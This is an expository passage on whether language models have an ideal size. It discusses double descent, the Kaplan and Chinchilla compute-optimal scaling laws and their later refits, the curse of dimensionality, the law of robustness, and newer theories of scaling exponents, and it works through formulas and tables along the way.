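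Wilson's running example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. The coefficient of x^j adds γ^j times its square to the loss, where γ is a number greater than 1. If the data lies on a straight line, the model fits a straight line, because using x² or x³ would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data is more complicated, the model uses higher powers as needed. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order one, and a 15th-order one with this penalty. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better on three problems of different difficulty, with training sets of different sizes.

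A penalty of this kind would also help with the 999 irrelevant inputs if it were heavier for them. But as with the remedy for Trunk's example, someone has to know which parameters to penalize more. A transformer's parameters have no natural order to guide that choice, as the powers of x in a polynomial do.

Wilson supports the argument with a bound that depends on how far a trained model can be compressed. Suppose a program can store the model in C bits and there are n independent training examples. For a classifier's error rate, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that

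test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 20) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and a model that compresses to 1,000 bits, the added term is about 0.19. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with a million parameters has the same guarantee as one with fifty if both compress to the same size and fit the training data equally well. The VC bound, by contrast, grows with the range of data that a family of models could fit. Both bounds are only upper limits.

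So far this explains why a large model may be harmless, but Wilson also makes a stronger claim, that larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions than smaller ones. If he is right, adding parameters is itself a form of regularisation. The smallest-norm solutions in least squares behave this way, since the smallest norm that fits the data cannot rise as parameters are added. For deep networks the evidence is mostly experimental. Training tends to find more compressible solutions in larger networks. In a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson agreed that the source of this bias is still somewhat mysterious. He described the existing explanations as partly "hand wavy" and called the matter one of the most important open questions in the field.

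Researchers were still studying double descent in 2026. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also approaches it through compression, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines it in diffusion models, which are best known for generating images.

### Whether parameter count is the right measure

Curth and colleagues, in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), object that double descent partly reflects how researchers count parameters. For example, another of Belkin's experiments used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. To enlarge a small model, Belkin and colleagues gave its trees more leaves, which lets each tree make finer distinctions. Once the trees fitted the training data perfectly, more leaves would have made no difference, so the researchers added more trees instead, which makes the predictions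 smoother. Their graph combines both changes on a single axis for model complexity, which tracks the number of leaves per tree up to the threshold and the number of trees beyond it.

In least squares, an extra parameter helps the model fit the training data more closely up to the same threshold, where the fit becomes perfect. Beyond it, each extra parameter adds solutions that fit perfectly, and the smallest-norm rule selects among them.

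Some measurements on neural networks support the objection. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses when it makes a prediction. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this number kept rising with size on training images, but on test images it fell once the networks had passed the interpolation threshold. The largest networks were thus behaving like simpler models on new images, and test error fell as well.

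If Curth and colleagues are right, the classical theory may be sound, as long as "complexity" means something like the effective number of parameters. Double descent would then be less surprising, but the ideal-size argument would gain little support. Its premise is about N, the actual number of parameters, which developers increase when they build a larger model. If raising N can make a model effectively simpler, the classical warning against complexity is not a reason to keep N small.

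### How much of this applies to language models

The double descent peak appears when regularisation is weak, and label noise makes it worse. Translation models from 2019 showed that transformers can have one. But those models trained for 80,000 steps on small sets of sentences, while large language models usually read a huge collection of text about once. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggests that early stopping and the usual training method may be why. Language models that train on limited data for many passes are closer to the 2019 conditions.

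If language models stay well below the interpolation threshold, they avoid the peak in test error, but the second descent is then no evidence that making them larger is harmless. A supporter of the ideal-size argument could say that they have not yet reached the bottom of the U. Double descent theory can't settle this, because it mainly concerns models near or beyond the threshold.

The theorems on tuned regularisation do cover models below the threshold, but those models are much simpler than language models. In random-feature regression the features stay fixed, whereas a transformer learns its features from the text. Adding a layer to a transformer also changes what all the later layers receive. The theorems are about squared error, while language models minimise the negative logarithm of a probability. Nakkiran and colleagues left the case of non-linear models open in 2020, and Simon and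 colleagues describe their own result as a first step towards a theorem about networks in general.

The theorems disprove the claim that every learning problem has an ideal model size, because they give a family of problems without one. But they can't rule out an ideal size for transformers trained on text. Testing for one requires training transformers of different sizes and comparing their test losses.

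## The case that the best size moves with compute and data

A larger model needs more arithmetic for every token it processes. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to choose between a large model trained on little text and a small one trained on a lot. A very small model has too few parameters to predict text well, and a very large one gets too little training, so a size in between gives the lowest test loss. Researchers who study scaling laws therefore accept that language models have an ideal size, but only for a given compute budget, and that size grows with the budget.

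The budget is training compute, C, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For each token, a transformer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. For a fixed C, doubling the number of parameters halves the number of tokens.

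### How fast the best size grows

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". They trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When data was plentiful, each doubling of model size cut test loss by about 5%. The best model size for a compute budget C was proportional to C^0.73, so ten times as much compute called for a model more than five times as large, but less than twice as much text.

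The large models of the next two years fitted this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In the most direct of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, adjusting the amount of text so that every run at a given budget used the same amount of compute. At each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased. The model size with the lowest loss grew in proportion to the compute budget raised to the power 0.49.

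Their other methods gave similar exponents. In one, they trained models of each size for several lengths of time and picked the size with the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. In the other, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave 0.46. When they repeated the fixed-budget method on a different collection of web text and on computer code, they got 0.50 and 0.53.

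With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute means using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, compared with about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much text under the older exponent of 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommendations by training one model of each size with 10^21 FLOP. The model with 2.8 billion parameters ended with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion, the size based on the older exponent.

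Each of the nine fixed-budget curves is U-shaped, as expected if models had an ideal size, but the larger models on each curve also train on less text. With 3 × 10^21 FLOP, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 500 billion tokens, while one with 10 billion parameters can train on only 50 billion. This shortage of text could explain the entire rise in loss past each curve's minimum.

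Training a model somewhat larger or smaller than the best size also takes fairly little extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size can reach the same loss with at most about 20% more compute.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. The 2020 study used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, so it measured the results of shorter training partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than a shorter schedule would have produced, and Hoffmann and colleagues thought this made extra text look less useful than extra parameters.

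Later experiments suggest that the schedule explains little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time, using 16 sizes of model from 5 million to 901 million parameters. On one of their two data sets, the exponent started at 0.84. (The figure in the 2020 study was 0.88 before a correction for batch size, the amount of text in each training step, reduced it to 0.73.)

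The first correction was to count the compute used by the model's last layer, which the 2020 study had left out. This lowered the exponent to 0.71. The second was to shorten the warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero. The original warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so long that some small models reached their best use of compute before it ended. Shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, lowered it only to 0.57. Finally, Porian and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the batch size and one other training setting separately for each size of model. The exponent was then 0.50, even though the learning rate in these last runs was not lowered over time.

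Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to the 2020 study's parameter count, which left out the embeddings, a table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. They estimated that this table makes up less than 5% of a model that has a billion other parameters, but more than 80% of a model that has a million. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are, so the best size appears to grow faster than it does. In a test with five tiny models, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

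Both explanations concern details that matter a lot in small models but very little in large ones, so the exponent near 0.5 is the better guide for large models. The dispute was only about how fast the best size rises with compute, and none of these studies found that it stayed the same.

### A formula for test loss

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

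E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the loss due to limited size, or how much worse the best possible transformer with N parameters would be than a perfect predictor. B/D^β is the loss due to limited training, because a real model is trained on only D tokens with a limited number of updates. A, B, α and β are positive constants. This decomposition resembles the one into bias and variance, with A/N^α in place of the squared bias.

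The 2022 study's original constants turned out to be wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that they implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the study's other two methods gave about 20. It also found the stated uncertainty implausible, because establishing the study's range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

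To check the fit, Besiroglu and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered the results of 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped before it found the best constants. The new constants give an exponent of 0.51 for the growth of the best size, with a standard error of 0.02, and a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. These results agree with those of the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the study's main results also still hold when the data are changed considerably, although systematic errors affect them more than random ones.

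Both α and β are well below 1, for reasons that involve the curse of dimensionality, so loss falls slowly as parameters and text increase. Increasing the parameters tenfold removes about 55% of the loss due to limited size, and increasing the text tenfold removes about 57% of the loss due to limited training.

If D stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the term for limited training is 0.075 for every size of model. The predicted loss is 1.97 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.93 for one with 700 billion. As models get larger, the predicted loss approaches 1.89, which is E plus 0.075, but it can't go below that without more text.

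### The best size for a given budget

To find the best size for a fixed amount of compute, replace D with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only variable:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. Their sum is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB(6N/C)^β

Solving for N gives the compute-optimal size:

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

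With the refitted constants, the best size is about 0.12 × (C/6)^0.513. The exponent depends only on α and β, which are nearly equal, so as compute increases, the best size and the best amount of text grow at nearly the same rate.

Training 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP. The best size for that budget under the formula is about 73 billion parameters, trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. If the budget rises 100-fold, the best size rises by a factor of 100^0.513, or 10.6, to about 770 billion parameters, and the best amount of text rises to about 12.7 trillion tokens. The predicted loss falls from 1.974 to 1.886, slightly below the formula's prediction for an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

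The table shows how the same increase in size can help or hurt, depending on what the developer holds fixed.

| Parameters | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Tokens affordable with 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP | Loss with that many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.07 | 14 trillion | 2.03 |
| 70 billion | 1.97 | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 1.93 | 140 billion | 2.03 |
| 7 trillion | 1.91 | 14 billion | 2.24 |

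If compute is fixed, 700 billion parameters are too many. A model of that size does better than a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, but training it takes ten times as much compute. In the scaling-law view, the ideal size N* depends on compute, C, and has no upper limit as long as both compute and text keep growing.

Developers often shorten this to a rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule applies only to minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

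### Chinchilla and Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that Gopher was much too large for the compute DeepMind had used to train it, and that the best size for that amount of compute was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had taken.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to tests such as MMLU than to loss, because Chinchilla's larger training set might have included more of the passages used to measure loss.

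A model had beaten another four times its size, which could look like evidence that smaller models are better. But Chinchilla had also read more than four times as much text. The refitted formula makes it possible to estimate the effects of size and text separately:

| | 300 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 2.03 | 1.97 (Chinchilla) |
| 280 billion parameters | 2.00 (Gopher) | 1.94 |

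For either amount of text, the larger model has the lower predicted loss. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by about 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but its additional training text lowers it by about 0.06. A model of Gopher's size trained on Chinchilla's text should have a lower loss than either, but training it would take four times as much compute as training Chinchilla.

Only Chinchilla and Gopher were trained; the other two losses in the table are predictions from the formula. The formula could not have predicted that the larger model would do worse with the same text. Chinchilla and Gopher also differed in their training algorithm, tokens and mix of sources, though Hoffmann and colleagues kept most of the design the same.

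### What the formula assumes about size

In the formula, N appears only in A/N^α, which shrinks as N grows. For any fixed D, the predicted loss therefore falls as the model grows, whatever positive constants the fit produces. If larger models started to do worse on a fixed amount of text, the formula would fit the data badly. A good fit is therefore some evidence that such harm was small in the models the researchers trained. But it can't refute the claim that every learning problem has an ideal size, because the form of the equation excludes one for fixed data.

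Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the loss from limited training depends only on the amount of data, D, because theory suggests that the training algorithm converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, N. This assumption is reasonable, but it excludes an effect known from classical statistics, that extra parameters can increase this loss. In linear regression, for example, each extra coefficient adds to the variance.

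A small change to the formula is enough to create an ideal size. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the true loss includes an extra term of 0.01 × N/D. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this term adds only 0.0005. That would be too small to detect, because Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about 0.02 between training runs that differ only in their random starting values. Yet with D fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would be lowest at about 1.4 trillion parameters, and it would be higher at 14 trillion than at 70 billion.

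A term like this would be most likely to show up in models trained on very little text for their size. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside were the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The formula fitted them poorly, and the cause was unclear. They were also trained on less text than those other models, so their higher losses aren't evidence that size itself did harm, but they show that the formula is least reliable for models that are very large for their data.

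Training runs with similar ratios of tokens to parameters are also a poor guide to other ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted several formulas to runs with a single ratio and tested them on runs with different ratios. On average, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in loss, and the 2020 study's formula explained 50%. A developer who always uses about 20 tokens per parameter therefore learns little about models that are large relative to their training text.

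In the 2020 formula, too, loss falls as size grows for any fixed D. Kaplan and colleagues chose it partly because they expected larger models to do better when each run ended once its test loss stopped improving. When they trained models of different sizes on small fixed data sets, extra size eventually stopped helping. Repeating a limited amount of text many times is a harsher test, and neither formula was designed for it. Most of the text in the 2022 runs was new to the model when it appeared, so there was little opportunity for overfitting.

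Theory doesn't settle which formula is right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a law with the same kinds of terms from assumptions about the statistical structure of tasks. But apart from the irreducible loss and some small corrections, the loss in this law equals the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. Once the data term is larger, extra parameters make almost no difference. Each amount of text would then have a size beyond which models stop improving, and more text would raise that size. It would be an ideal size in the weaker sense, in which larger models are wasteful but no worse.

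### How far the fits can extend

The largest model in the 2022 fits had 16 billion parameters, so the figure of 770 billion for a 100-fold larger budget is an extrapolation to almost 50 times that size. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for a budget of 10^26 FLOP, their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which puts the best size between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best size seemed to grow more slowly at the high end of their range, which suggests that the formula may overestimate the best size for very large budgets.

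Other equations may extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) tested one that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas. On one large set of runs, it predicted the loss of models larger than those in the fit with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reviewed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting could lead to significantly different conclusions. Many of the papers also left out details needed to reproduce their results.

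In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues warned about extrapolation and came close to predicting a permanent ideal size. Their laws for compute and data contradicted each other at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance near that point, though they thought the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In their interpretation, the loss would level off because the models would have extracted all the reliable information in the text.

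The contradiction arose because the 2020 study predicted that the amount of training text would grow very slowly with compute, at about C^0.27. Later work put the exponent close to 0.5. In the Chinchilla formula, the two predictions can't conflict, because the loss for any finite model is above the minimum possible with its amount of training text.

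## What the curse of dimensionality implies for model size

The curse of dimensionality concerns the dimensions of the input, but the second premise of the ideal-size argument applies it to parameters, treating each added parameter as a new dimension that needs far more data. To test the premise, we need to ask how having many input dimensions affects the best number of parameters.

Bellman encountered the curse of dimensionality as a shortage of computer memory. His method for planning a series of decisions, dynamic programming, uses a table that lists the value of every situation the planner might face. If each variable can take ten values, the table has ten entries for one variable, 1,000 for three and 10^20 for twenty. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) allowed 100 values per variable. One variable was easy and two were feasible, but three needed a million entries, more than the fast memory of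 the time could hold.

Each entry is a number the table stores, so the entries are its parameters. In its original form, the curse is that an accurate table for a function of many inputs needs an enormous number of parameters. This is a good reason to look for something better than a table, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect small models to do best.

### How much data many inputs require

Statisticians have a version of the same problem in which examples are scarce instead of memory. Suppose y depends on d inputs through an unknown smooth function, plus some noise, and a statistician has n examples. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best rate at which the error can fall as n grows. If the function can be differentiated s times, the squared error falls as

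n^(−2s/(2s + d))

No method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of that smoothness. For s = 1 and two inputs, the exponent is −1/2, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. With 20 inputs, the exponent is −1/11, and halving the error takes 2,048 times as many.

Smoothness can make up for dimension. A function of 20 inputs with s = 10 has an exponent of −1/2, the same as a function of two inputs with s = 1. A problem is hard when the function both has many inputs and can change abruptly in any direction.

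Model size doesn't appear in Stone's formula, which covers methods of every size. To see how the curse affects the best size, we need to consider a particular kind of model.

### An example with an ideal size

A simple choice is a table of averages. It divides the input space into N equal cells. For any point in a cell, it predicts the average y of the training examples in that cell. Each average is one parameter.

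The table makes two kinds of error. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, each cell has sides of length N^(−1/d). A function whose slope is about 1 changes by roughly that much across a cell, so treating it as constant there gives a squared error of about N^(−2/d). This is the squared bias. Each cell also contains about n/N examples, and if the noise has a variance of 1, their average is off by an amount with a variance of N/n. Leaving out constant factors,

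error = N^(−2/d) + N/n

For smoother functions, and a method that can take advantage of the smoothness, the first term becomes N^(−2s/d). The sum is lowest at

N = (2sn/d)^(d/(2s + d))

and at that size the error falls with n at exactly Stone's rate. The table below uses s = 1. A table with a single cell would have an error of about 1.

| Inputs | Best N with 1 million examples | Error | Best N with 100 million examples | Error |
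|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.035 | 270,000 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 35,000 | 0.39 | 2.3 million | 0.25 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 0.84 | 1.5 million | 0.77 |

The first premise of the ideal-size argument holds in this example, which uses no regularisation. With 20 inputs and a million examples, raising the number of cells, N, from 35,000 to 350,000 increases the error from 0.39 to 0.63.

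The curse of dimensionality increases the ideal model size as well as the error. Going from two inputs to 20 multiplies the error by almost 200 and the best number of parameters by 35. With two inputs, 1,000 cells make a fairly fine grid, about 32 by 32. With 20 inputs, splitting every axis in two takes about a million cells, so a model with 35,000 cells is still very coarse and has more to gain from extra cells.

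With a million examples, the best size rises with dimension until there are about 21 inputs, then declines slowly because extra cells help too little to justify the noise they add. A defender of the argument could point to this decline, but even with 100 inputs the best size is 16 times what it is with two.

The ideal size also grows with the amount of data, as it did in Trunk's example, and it grows faster when there are more inputs. A hundredfold increase in examples multiplies the ideal size by 10 with two inputs, by 66 with 20 inputs and by 91 with 100 inputs. In very high dimensions, the ideal size is almost proportional to the amount of data.

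Solving the formula for n gives the number of examples needed for a model with N parameters. With s = 1, n = (d/2) × N^(1 + 2/d). For d = 20 inputs, doubling the number of parameters requires about 2.1 times as many examples. If each parameter acted as a new dimension, doubling the parameters would square the amount of data needed.

The data and parameters needed grow exponentially with the number of inputs if the target accuracy stays fixed. Matching the two-input error of 0.002 with 20 inputs would take about 10^31 examples and more than 10^27 parameters, so anyone who required that accuracy would have too little data and too small a model.

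### Fitting noisy examples smoothly

The table of averages removes noise by having far fewer parameters than examples. Some networks instead fit every training example, including the noise, and dimension increases the size they need in a different way.

Passing a curve through n points means solving n equations, which generally takes about n adjustable numbers. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that doing it smoothly takes about n × d. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A classifier with a large constant may change its answer when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. For a model with N parameters that fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow, the constant is at least about

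√(nd/N)

With a million examples in 100 dimensions, a model with a million parameters has a constant of at least about 10. Bringing the limit down to 1 takes 100 million parameters. (These figures leave out factors that don't depend much on n, d or N.)

The proof compares the chance that a single smooth function matches a list of random labels with the number of functions a model can represent. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every point, so it is very unlikely to match the labels. If the function has Lipschitz constant L and its inputs have d dimensions, the chance that it matches n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with N parameters can represent roughly e^N meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of matching, N has to be at least about nd/L², which is the same bound rearranged.

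Bubeck and Sellke compared the result with earlier experiments on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, in which other researchers had trained networks to resist small changes to the images. Accuracy on altered images jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, n × d is roughly between 1 million and 10 million. That is closer to the experimental results than n alone, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative" because it depends on guesses about both the dimension and the noise.

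The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out so that smooth functions are nearly constant, as they are on a high-dimensional sphere. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped this assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and got a weaker bound of about √(n/N), so for some data about n parameters may be enough. They also found that when there are extremely many examples for the dimension, noisy points lie so close together that any model fitting them must have steep slopes, of at least about n^(1/d), however many parameters it has.

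The original theorem also used squared error, which language models don't minimise. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extended it to a wider family of losses. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), this family includes the common classification losses.

The size requirement applies only to models that fit the noise in their training data, which large language models usually don't, so none of this proves that language models need to be huge. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level avoids the requirement. But where the theorem does apply, a smooth model must be larger when its input has more dimensions, which is the opposite of what the second premise of the ideal-size argument suggests.

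### The dimension of text

In the worked example, the first term of the error falls as N^(−2/d), so someone who didn't know d could work it out by measuring how quickly larger models improve. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, applied this idea to neural networks. (Jared Kaplan also led the scaling-law study of the same year.)

The derivation starts with the same cells. If a model predicts a constant in each cell, its error is proportional to the cell's width, so its squared error scales as N^(−2/d). Many networks do better because they fit a sloping straight piece in each cell. The remaining error comes only from the function's curvature and is proportional to the square of the width, so the squared error scales as N^(−4/d).

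For a language model, the loss above the irreducible loss is roughly proportional to the squared error in the predicted probabilities, so it should shrink at the same rate. Sharma and Kaplan then replace the number of input variables with the intrinsic dimension, d. They expect a network to discard the variation that doesn't matter for its task and use its parameters to divide what remains into cells. Halving the width of every cell takes 2^d times as many parameters.

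The exponent for model size is therefore about 4/d. Strictly, this is a minimum, because a function with simple structure can be easier to learn than a typical function of d variables.

To check this, they measured d separately, using the distances from each data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points, which is half of them when d is 1 and about one in 1,000 when d is 10. They applied the method to the numbers inside trained networks, usually those in the last layer before the output.

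The cleanest tests used artificial problems. A random "teacher" network computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent throughout that range.

They also built a teacher that added the outputs of two separate three-input networks. The data now had a dimension of about six, but the students improved with size as quickly as if it were three, apparently because they had learned the two parts separately. This illustrates why 4/d is only a minimum, and how a network can avoid some of the curse when a problem splits into smaller ones.

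Results from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also fit the theory well, although even the smallest classifiers overfitted somewhat. Sharma and Kaplan derived their law for unlimited data and expected it to stop holding once a network starts to overfit a finite data set. So their theory doesn't rule out an ideal model size for a fixed data set.

The test on language was much less conclusive. The exponent of 0.076 in the 2020 scaling study implies a dimension of 4/0.076, or about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. The result is consistent with 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, but 4/90 is about 0.044, so any exponent above that would be consistent too. The measurement is also doubtful, because the method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but usually underestimates higher ones. The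 journal version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022), plots the language result only as a lower bound. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the measured dimension was about 7, so text may not have one intrinsic dimension.

The implied dimension also depends heavily on how researchers fit the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.34 for model size, which implies a dimension of about 12.

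Much of the difference comes from the irreducible loss, which the 2020 fit assumed to be zero. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the loss due to limited size falls with an exponent of 0.35. With unlimited text, the formula predicts a total loss of 2.61 for 100 million parameters and 2.17 for a billion. Fitting a power law to those two totals, without subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.82, would give an exponent of only 0.08. The same fit between a billion and 10 billion parameters would give 0.04, and text would appear to have about 100 dimensions.

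Sharma and Kaplan's theory describes how the loss approaches its irreducible level, so 12 is the number to compare with their measurement of 90. This is a worse match than 53 was. Either text is far simpler than a typical function of 90 variables, as in the example with two separate teachers, or something other than the dimension of the text sets the exponent.

All of these figures are much smaller than 1,000, the number of tokens in a fairly short text. Under this theory, a smooth function that varied in 1,000 independent directions would give an exponent of about 0.004, so doubling a model's size would remove less than 0.3% of its reducible loss. Language models improve much faster than that as they grow, so they must be using some structure in text, whether or not a single number can describe it.

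### Two newer accounts of the exponents

Two explanations from 2026 don't rely on an intrinsic dimension. One attributes the slow improvement to the statistics of language, and the other attributes it mostly to the design of the models.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that words further back are less useful for predicting the next word. It describes this with two exponents, β and γ. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β), and the unpredictability of a token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ).

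A model can only learn from correlations that show up in its training text. With D tokens, chance alone makes measured correlations wrong by about 1/√D. Correlations at distance n therefore stand out from the noise only if n^(−β) is larger than D^(−1/2), so the furthest useful distance is about D^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining loss above the minimum falls as

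D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text would let a model use tokens about 3.7 times as far back and would cut the loss above the minimum by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, they predicted an exponent of 0.141. Transformers they trained from scratch on different amounts of each dataset improved at about the predicted rates.

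The prediction has no constants fitted to the learning curves. It does use trained models to estimate γ, because nobody can count how often every long string of tokens occurs, but several kinds of model gave similar estimates. The plots rescale the whole loss without subtracting an irreducible part, so comparing these exponents directly with Chinchilla's would be risky.

In language modeling, the curse of dimensionality depends on the learning method. Like Skalse's lookup table, a program that counted which token followed each context would need an impractical amount of text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to have a similar problem. Their transformers seemed to avoid it, because they learned to use nearby tokens faster than they extended their range to distant ones. If this is right, transformers improve slowly because distant words carry little information, not because there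 are so many possible contexts.

Their evidence covers ranges of only a few tens of tokens, far shorter than the contexts current models use. They also made sure that model size and compute didn't limit the results, so the theory gives an exponent for data but not for model size.

Liu (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a summary of three papers written with colleagues, does give an exponent for N. It adds together three sources of loss:

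- **Width.** A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is its width. It needs to represent many more features than that, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. (Researchers call this superposition.) The resulting loss falls as 1/m.
- **Depth.** The layers mostly make similar small corrections, so together they reduce error by averaging. This part of the loss falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.
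- **Training time.** When only a few tokens are plausible, the model has to push their probabilities up and the rest close to zero. The training signal fades as it gets nearer to the right answer, and this part of the loss falls as one over the cube root of training time.

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N grows as the cube of m, so the parts of the loss due to width and depth both fall as N^(−1/3). This exponent is very close to Chinchilla's 0.34. Liu also fitted separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 of the training runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, compared with predicted values of 1, 1 and 1/3.

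Liu concludes that the loss won't level off above the irreducible loss at any finite size. The ideal-size argument predicts the opposite. Liu's conclusion assumes that the three mechanisms keep working in models larger than anyone has tested. Like the Chinchilla formula, a sum of three falling terms couldn't show an ideal size even if there were one.

Cagnetta and colleagues attribute the exponents to the text, so a different collection of text can have different exponents, while Liu attributes them to features that almost all language models share and holds that the details of the data hardly matter. If Liu is right, the "dimension" of 12 arises only because 4/12 happens to equal 1/3, and it reflects a property of transformers rather than of text.

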